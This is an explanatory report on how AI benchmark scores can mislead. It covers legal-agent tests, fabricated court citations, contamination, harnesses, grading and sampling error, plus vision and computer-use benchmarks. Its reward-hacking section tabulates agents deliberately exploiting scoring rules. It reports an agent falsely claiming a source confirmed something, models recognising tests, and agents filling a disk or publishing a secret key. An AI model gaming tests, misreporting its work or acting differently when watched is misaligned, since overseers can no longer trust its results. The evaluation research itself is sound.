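LAB has more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. By this formula, a model that satisfies 96.3% of them would pass about 10% of tasks, and one that satisfies 99% would pass about 55%. Actual pass rates can be higher because errors tend to cluster in the hard tasks.

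In Harvey's first results, from late May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of the tasks in a private test set. GPT-5.5, which earned grades from A+ to B+ in Maryland that spring, completed 2.1% (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*).

Harvey also found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped any later review scored 1.2 points lower. These are large differences when the top score is 7.1%. They are only correlations, but they point to a habit of checking and revising that a 30-minute exam essay can barely measure.

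### Results in November 2026

Scores have risen since then. Two independent testing companies now run LAB on 120 private tasks. On November 19, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 27.1% of tasks completed and 96.3% of individual criteria met. With 120 tasks, chance can easily shift a pass rate of this size by about four percentage points, so Argon's lead over the next few models is uncertain.

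The other company, Artificial Analysis, adds a check for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a hallucination that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first with 20.8%, ahead of the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra.

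Some models appear in both rankings:

| Model | Tasks passed (Vals AI) | Tasks passed (Artificial Analysis) | Serious hallucinations per task (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
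| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two companies use different harnesses and different AI judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the hallucination check probably explains much of the change in ranking. The score of Meta's Muse Wonder fell by more than half from one test to the other, while that of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose answers rarely mislead the reader, fell very little. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads many general benchmarks, scores poorly on both.

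Each column also allows a fair comparison over time, because each company tested the older and newer models under the same conditions. Whatever happened on Maryland's exams, pass rates on these tests did not plateau between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months apart. The rate more than doubled at Vals AI and rose from 8.6% to 15.0% at Artificial Analysis.

### How to read a low pass rate

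Gemini 4 Argon satisfied 96.3% of the criteria on LAB, but its pass rate was only 27% because it seldom got everything right in the same piece of work. It also answered 88.3% of questions correctly on LegalBench, a large collection of short legal questions, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. The bar exam allows far more errors, and GPT-4 passed it with about three quarters of the points.

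It is also unclear how well human lawyers would do under the all-pass rule, since Harvey's launch articles give no score for them. A junior lawyer's first draft might well miss one point in 60. Harvey also later removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy, each of which would have made its task impossible to pass.

LAB shows that high exam grades are a poor reason to expect finished legal work that needs no review. Grades would justify that expectation only if a model that answers exam questions well can also complete a client's work well, and evidence for this is missing. For the reasons above, LAB does not prove that GPT-5.5 is a worse lawyer than a student with the same grades.

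Models also satisfy far fewer of the individual criteria on larger tasks. In a harder version of LAB, a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents, as in a real review of a company before its sale. None of the standard models and coding agents that Harvey tested satisfied more than 43.8% of the criteria. Finance is similarly difficult. PRBench, a test from the data company Scale AI, covers demanding professional questions in finance and law. On its 250 hardest questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 satisfied 36.0% of the experts' criteria.

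In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), law professors preferred AI answers to those of their peers. Single answers are closer to an exam than to a deal memo, so this result is consistent with both the high exam grades and the low pass rates on LAB.

### Harvey's interest in the test

Harvey earns money from the kind of work that LAB measures. According to its press release *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You*, it has more than 1,500 customers, and its investors include the OpenAI Startup Fund. Low scores for general models help make the case for a specialized product.

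Harvey now also has its own model, Tenet, which is based on Kimi K3 and was trained on tasks with the same structure as LAB's. Harvey reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many of LAB's private tasks as Kimi K3 does and ranks second overall. Tenet also did better on other companies' legal tests, which it had not trained on, and this suggests that the training did more than prepare it for LAB. But Harvey ran most of these comparisons itself.

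Guha and colleagues warn that the owner of a benchmark makes many choices that affect the result. The legal AI company Paxton AI advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark." The data it used was so easy that very simple programs that only check which words occur in a text come close to a perfect score.

LAB is less open to this objection because Harvey has published most of the tasks and outside companies run the private ones. But Harvey still wrote the tasks and the criteria, and Artificial Analysis developed its hallucination check with Harvey.

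### Invented citations in court

Lawyers must make sure that every case they cite exists and supports their point. The bar exam hardly tests this, because candidates never have to look up a case outside the exam papers. LAB has a similar gap because its agents work from a fixed set of documents and, at Vals AI, without internet access.

This gap has become a familiar problem in court. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). At the end of 2025 it contained an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue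 Irritating Overworked Judges*). By October 10, 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). That month, a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The total has tripled in less than a year, but it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented cases the courts missed. More people are also using the tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the decisions in the database involve people without a lawyer, who often have no easy way to check a citation.

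Charlotin also records filings that misrepresent real cases. A quick search would reveal an invented case, but someone has to read the judgment to find a misrepresentation. In one British immigration appeal from November 2025, he lists one made-up case and four misrepresented ones.

Software companies have tried to solve the problem by connecting models to legal databases, so that the models receive real documents before they answer. This helps, but the tools tested in one 2025 article still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A Thomson Reuters research tool did worst, and the company responded that its internal error rate was 10%. Guha and colleagues note that different test questions may explain the gap, but Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions, so outsiders cannot check.

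These figures are for older tools. Artificial Analysis's results suggest that some current models hallucinate much less, at least when given the source documents. The rate varies widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra produced about six serious hallucinations per 100 tasks at its highest effort setting, while Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 75.

Courts hold the people who file a document responsible for it, whichever tool they used. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already decided the case against his side as a penalty (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the third, who had received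 the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

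## Why a test score can be too high or too low

GPT-4's bar exam score is good evidence that the model could pass the exam, but much weaker evidence that it could do a lawyer's work. The two conclusions differ in validity, meaning how well the score supports them.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) divides reasoning from a test score into two steps, first from the score to the ability the test measured, then from that ability to what people care about. Neither step has to be exact for a ranking to be correct. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Scores at the ends of the scale are also hard to interpret, because a model that scores zero may still have some of the ability, and one that scores 100% may still have room to improve.

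Articles that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found such evidence in only 53% of the articles. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One example in the paper is a math competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

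Even a well-designed test can give a misleading score. The main causes are contamination, the harness and its settings, faulty grading, reward hacking and chance.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a model's score rises when it has seen the answers in training. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and no clue to which was correct, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. He then trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, from about 25%. Most of the gain remained when he reworded the tasks.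 The models were much smaller than frontier models and saw each answer many times, so the effect on a frontier model could be larger or smaller.

Developers look for contamination by searching the training data for text from the test. For GPT-4's exams in 2023, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and from the data used in the first stage of training. It then picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and searched for them in that data. If any of the three appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions.

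The check found no contamination in the bar exam but flagged 39% of the LSAT questions. Without those questions, GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169, although removing contaminated questions should lower a score. The flagged questions may have been harder. The check also ignored the answers, so it could flag a question because its reading passage was available online, even if the question itself was not in the training data.

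The check could also miss contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that a small difference in wording could prevent a match. It also did not check the much smaller dataset from the later stage of training, where it thought exam questions were unlikely to appear. AI Snake Oil's newsletter article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* called the method "superficial and sloppy" at the time.

Later research supports the criticism. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks but worded differently. OpenAI's method caught 6.5% of these duplicates for one benchmark and 0.3% for the other. The researchers estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training items are duplicates of this kind. When they trained models on data containing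 reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark at that rate, scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no duplicate in the data. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks.

The 0% for the bar exam therefore means that OpenAI found no copied passages. GPT-4 could still have trained on study guides that discuss the same kinds of cases in other words. Law students study from such guides too, but a model may improve on bar questions without improving as much on other legal questions.

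By 2026, contamination had made SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, much less useful. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, so both the problems and the fixes are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less contamination.

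The best way to avoid testing a model on questions it saw in training is to use questions that are newer than its training data or that the evaluator has kept private. Evaluators who publish their questions can put them behind a password or add a distinctive marker, called a canary string, that helps developers find the questions in training data and remove them.

### Old and new software flaws

Fresh questions can also show how much an older test might overstate a model's ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on the version built from software flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI created the new version because of concerns that models had learned about the older flaws in training. Such contamination could well explain part of the 61-point gap, because information about older flaws has had more time to enter training data.

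The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, because software companies keep adding protections. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws in the new set may not allow a successful attack under the test's rules, in which case even a perfect model could not score 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell sharply, which is consistent with either explanation. Testing a model trained before both sets of flaws became public could help separate the explanations, since contamination could not affect its scores. But a model that old would probably be too weak to score well on either set.

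The 39% is still the safer estimate of how well GPT-6 Astra can exploit flaws that did not appear in its training. New tests do not always produce such low scores. Astra scored 88% on SRE-Bench, which was also new.

### Harness, settings and effort

A score can also change with the way an evaluator runs the test. The footnotes to OpenAI's September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra with other models list many differences in conditions:

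- On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. It says that it did not tune the wording for the test.
- On BenchCAD, the scores of the Claude models come from a version of the test with three modifications.
- On ExploitGym, another security test, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, although it says this made little difference. The score listed for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.
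- On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead.

These choices are defensible, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret. On the main FrontierCode test, Astra scored 53.3% and Fable 5 scored 53.5%. The extra instruction could easily have changed their order.

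The table also gives each model's best score at any effort setting, which can be too high partly because of luck. Suppose a model's true score is the same at five settings, and chance varies each result with a standard deviation of about three points. The highest of the five results will then be about 3.5 points too high on average. More effort often produces better answers, so only part of the best score's lead over the other settings is luck.

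Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models independently, warns that choices at every stage of testing make any two scores hard to compare. According to The Decoder, Epoch found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

A weak harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5% on the new exploit test because the test stopped it after 300 turns. With looser limits, it scored 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a harness that carried its reasoning over from one step to the next.

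ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, defends standard settings as the fairest way to compare models, The Decoder reports. OpenAI responds that a benchmark always measures the model together with the software around it. A standard harness is better for ranking models, while a harness adapted to the model is better for finding out what it can do. Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing both scores with their settings, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

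Safeguards can lower scores too. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three science tests because the models refused to answer most of the questions. If the refusals had counted as errors, the scores would have been a poor measure of what the models know.

### Grading

Most benchmarks use automatic grading. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of the benchmarks checked at least some answers for an exact match with an answer key, while 17% used AI graders and 13% used human ratings. Automatic checks are cheap and treat every model the same way, but errors in the answer key or the test program can make the scores wrong.

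Errors in a test's answer key limit how high a model can legitimately score. MMLU, a broad knowledge test that was popular until about 2025, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model can hardly score much more than 93% on it without cheating.

SWE-bench Verified has a larger problem of this kind. Its tasks come with test programs that check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some test programs required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless the model named a new function "get_annotation." Others tested for features that were not in the description.

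The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to show progress. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. The benchmark could therefore understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others.

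Automatic graders can also be too generous. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passed a research task after opening a web page that showed only the introduction to a list. The agent said that the article directly confirmed an artwork's place on the list, although the list itself had never loaded.

Human graders can notice such errors and accept a good answer that nobody expected, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. When two of the researchers independently judged 39 successful runs, they agreed on whether the agent deserved to pass in 34 of them, and the same researcher was stricter in all five disagreements.

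AI graders cost less and can assess long answers, but they can be inconsistent and tend to give credit too easily. Researchers usually address this by comparing the AI graders' judgments with people's. Both researchers chose the same one of three detailed labels for 31 runs, and the AI graders matched them on all 31. This is encouraging, but a grader that is wrong 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 31 right. The cases on which people agree are also probably easier to grade.

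### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an agent might copy an existing solution when it was supposed to work out its own. Training can encourage this behavior because a program that rewards correct results gives a copied solution the same reward as an original one.

Luo and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They counted a run as reward hacking only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. These are their results for SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in February:

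| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A high score on this benchmark in mid-2026 was therefore poor evidence that a model could solve the tasks itself. However, the percentages also depend on the counting method and the test conditions. The researchers counted a task if any successful attempt on it involved reward hacking, and the models did not all have the same access to outside information and project history. The recent drop could be due to better behavior, stricter test conditions or both.

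The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that were easy to exploit, which makes their rates look better, but this explains only a small part of the drop at Anthropic. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1.

Reward hacking was much rarer on other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues found it in 13% of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested older models, found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

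Evaluators can repair a benchmark by removing access to the answers, but they have to test the repair with new attempts. After one of Scale AI's early repairs, an agent still found a second copy of the protected material. Another repair worked but made the task much harder. Three models had solved it with outside help, but without that help only one of nine new attempts succeeded, by Fable 5.

Models often identify a task as a likely test. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that some coding models recognized the test setting. Models may therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

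### Sampling error

Test questions are a sample of all the questions that an evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For GPT-4's 75.7% on 200 bar questions, the margin is:

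1.96 × √(0.757 × 0.243 / 200) ≈ 0.059

The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the interval runs from roughly 70% to 82%. GPT-4's rank depends on where in that range its score falls. By Martínez's estimates, two scores in the range can be 23 percentile points apart among first-time test takers on the multiple-choice part.

The margin above reflects which questions happened to be on the exam, so repeating the same test, as Martínez did, does not remove it. Repetition evens out the randomness in a model's answers.

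GPT-4's lead over the students, who averaged 68.0%, is just larger than the margin of error. Its results in single subjects are much less certain. The 200 questions cover seven subjects, with about 29 questions each, so the margin of error for its 61.1% in civil procedure is about 18 points. Its two-point lead over the students in that subject could easily be due to chance, and so could its small deficit in constitutional law. Its 18-point lead in contracts is harder to attribute to chance.

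Halving a test's margin of error takes four times as many questions. OpenAI's new exploit test has 20 flaws, so the margin around Astra's 39% is about 21 points. That is large enough to make the exact figure unreliable, but far too small to explain why Astra scored below 100%.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. Suppose one gets 150 of 200 questions right and the other 156, and they differ on only 14 questions. The margin of error for the three-point difference is then about four points, compared with about eight if each had answered a separate set of questions. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

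### Who reports the score

Most of the first scores for a new model come from its developer, which benefits from high scores and chooses which tests to report. OpenAI's September table has no score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on any test of computer use or cybersecurity. But it does include comparisons that GPT-6 Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

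Developers rarely seem to exaggerate their results on simple tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a multiple-choice test, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most developers' scores closely matched its own. But tests of agents give developers much more room to choose a favorable harness, time limit and grading method.

Unlike outsiders, developers can also search the training data for test questions, examine a model's full reasoning and test versions that the public cannot use. But the version they test may differ slightly from the one customers get. OpenAI notes that its research setup can produce slightly different answers than ChatGPT does.

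Outside evaluators can test competing models under the same conditions, and Epoch AI publishes its settings. But evaluators have limited budgets, and ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 and $19,000. They also usually cannot search the training data, though they can prompt a model to reproduce a test question or its solution, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models on SWE-bench Verified. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the material, but failure doesn't rule out that it trained on it.

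## Reading images and operating a computer

GPT-4's bar exam score doesn't measure vision, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report includes a rough test of it, comparing GPT-4's scores on many exams with and without image input. On the math part of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with image input and 157 without. Image input may have helped it read the charts, but a difference of this size proves little about vision, because the version with image input also scored four points higher on the verbal part, which has no pictures, and two points lower on a chemistry exam.

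### How an image becomes input

The developers of the leading models do not publish their full designs. Published models of this kind mostly work as follows:

1. Software shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit.
2. The software cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel.
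3. A neural network called an encoder turns each patch into a new list of numbers that also reflects the patch's position and surroundings.
4. Many systems then merge neighboring patches to save computation. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, or 1,024 after merging in groups of four.
5. The language model receives the results as image tokens, in one sequence with the text of the question.

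Shrinking a screenshot is the most obvious way to lose detail. A screenshot from a 4K display is 3,840 pixels wide. If the software reduces it to 1,280, a character 18 pixels high becomes 6 pixels high, and an 8 may look like a 3. The lost pixels can't be restored from the smaller image, but an agent with the right tools can crop the area from the original and submit it at full size. Scores with and without tools are therefore not comparable.

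Merging can lose detail too, such as whether two thin lines touch or only pass close to each other. Training can also lead an encoder to leave out detail, because many encoders learn from photographs paired with captions. Training on a caption like "a dog on a beach" rewards the encoder for recording the dog and the beach, but not how far the dog is from the water.

### Recognizing, locating and reasoning

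Reading an image involves at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. To save a document from a screenshot of a word processor, for example, a model may have to recognize that there is a Save button, locate it by giving coordinates that fall inside it, and reason about whether saving now would overwrite a colleague's changes.

*Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 paper by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, found that models able to describe photographs and discuss complicated charts often failed at visual tasks a child could do. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models had to count the points where two lines crossed, say whether two circles overlapped, name the circled letter in a word, and follow colored routes on a simple subway map. On average they got fewer than 60% right, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three quarters.

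OpenAI's September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra with other models does not include this test, but some newer tests require similar skills. In sheet music, a note's height on the staff determines its pitch, so misjudging it slightly produces a wrong note. OpenAI tested how accurately its models could transcribe printed string quartets, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Sol's transcriptions would have been nearly useless to a musician, and Astra's still contained errors.

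ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can locate items on a screen. The model receives a screenshot of professional software and a short instruction, and has to point to the right button, icon or menu. The average target fills about 0.07% of the image, or roughly 76 by 76 pixels on a 4K display. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra pointed to the right place 92.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. OpenAI lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5.

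The improvement matters more over a series of clicks. If misses were independent, ten clicks of this difficulty would all hit their targets 47% of the time at Astra's rate and 7% of the time at Sol's. In practice, an agent can often notice a miss and try again. ScreenSpot-Pro's instructions describe the target, so the benchmark does not measure whether the model would have chosen the right button itself.

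Reading charts is still difficult. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the abilities that improved in the company's newest models, but Fable 5.2 scored only 73.4% on the chart-reading test Chartography.

### How an agent uses a screen

A computer-using agent works in the same kind of loop as other agents, with screenshots as its main source of information. The model responds to each screenshot with an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The harness carries out the action, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a page on an earlier computer-use benchmark, lists the basic actions as click, type, scroll, drag and wait. Some harnesses also supply an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and text fields that screen readers for blind people use.

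Many agents can write code instead of using the screen as a person would, which may be faster than clicking. In tests with the newer benchmark OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between these and the visible interface. A good computer-use score may therefore depend heavily on programming.

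### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

The original OSWorld benchmark consists mostly of small tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of that benchmark, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a PDF guide, fills in an old-fashioned web portal, and matches receipts in an email account with charges on a bank's website. It also has to find an employee number in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another AI model.

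When the agent stops, a program inspects the state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The checkpoints carry different weights. An AI judge decides those that a program cannot check, such as whether an email is appropriate, and they make up 11.5% of the total. The benchmark then produces two figures:

- The partial score is the average share of the points that the agent earned on each task.
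- The completion rate is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint.

OSWorld 2.0 results can be reported as a partial score, which gives credit for each correct step, or as a completion rate, which counts only fully completed tasks. An agent that correctly does 26 of the 27 equally weighted steps in filing a claim but doesn't submit it earns a partial score of 96% and no credit toward its completion rate. Epoch AI's chart uses the completion rate, while OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra uses the partial score.

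| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026, all tasks | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026, all tasks | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026, offline tasks | 65.7% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026, offline tasks | 70.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026, offline tasks | 72.6% | not listed |

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, and the share of tasks it finished is probably much lower. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rival model had a partial score of 77.9% but a completion rate of 41.7%. These figures cannot be compared directly with Astra's because, as OpenAI points out in a footnote, Anthropic's published tests of Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading.

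The completion rate and partial score can also be used to calculate how far an agent got, on average, on the tasks it did not finish. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, so the other 34.2 points of its partial score came from the 79.4% it left unfinished, an average of 43% per unfinished task. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 averaged about 62%. This partial work may give a user a useful start or create extra work, depending on which steps are missing.

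OpenAI also reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, based on simulations of how long each step would take. Both times are shorter than the median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person, but the human figure is for a finished task on the full set, while the models' times include failed attempts on a subset.

Scores have continued to rise. The highest is Claude Fable 5.2's partial-credit score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra also scored about seven points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than in OpenAI's September test, so the newer version or its settings may explain some of the increase.

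### What goes wrong on the computer

The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that by the summer of 2026, agents had come to fail more often by forgetting a requirement, missing new information or not checking the result than by struggling with basic clicking or coding. The more common failures are problems of planning more than of vision.

Precise visual work was still a weakness for some models. The benchmark includes 45 tasks that depend on exact shapes or layouts, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD. Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on these with partial credit, compared with about 49% overall. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2%, slightly above its overall score. A low score on such a task does not prove that vision was the cause, since the agent may have failed earlier for another reason.

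GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a narrower test of computer-aided design, up from Sol's 83.3%. Narrow tests like this leave out much of what makes a whole design job hard, including finding the right files and noticing when the instructions have changed.

Agents can also do damage while earning a good score. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes free and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Another agent published a project along with a secret key that gave access to an online service. OpenAI tests models on computer tasks chosen to provoke this kind of mistake. Without the usual product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on 22.0% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 on 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra on 2.4%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the test.

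### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to find out what these actions do. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

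The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested each game on ten members of the public and included it only if at least two of them finished every level (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score rewards players for using few actions. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions, h, among the people who completed it. If the model needs a actions, its score for the level is:

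level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15.

This rule makes low scores look worse than the number of finished levels would suggest. Suppose a model finishes four of five levels and always needs twice as many actions as people. Its score is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or about 17%. If it had used the same number of actions as people on each of those levels, it would have scored 67%.

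At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The Next Web recommends comparing the 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both scores came from the standard harness. News reports often use the 99.9% instead.

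ARC Prize reports that Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the harness that preserved its reasoning. At the maximum setting, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human median. Once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

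Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, writing, for example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. Such notes turn a picture into text that later steps can use.

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game. The people in the foundation's tests received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Several models have since come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those from the standard harness:

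| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

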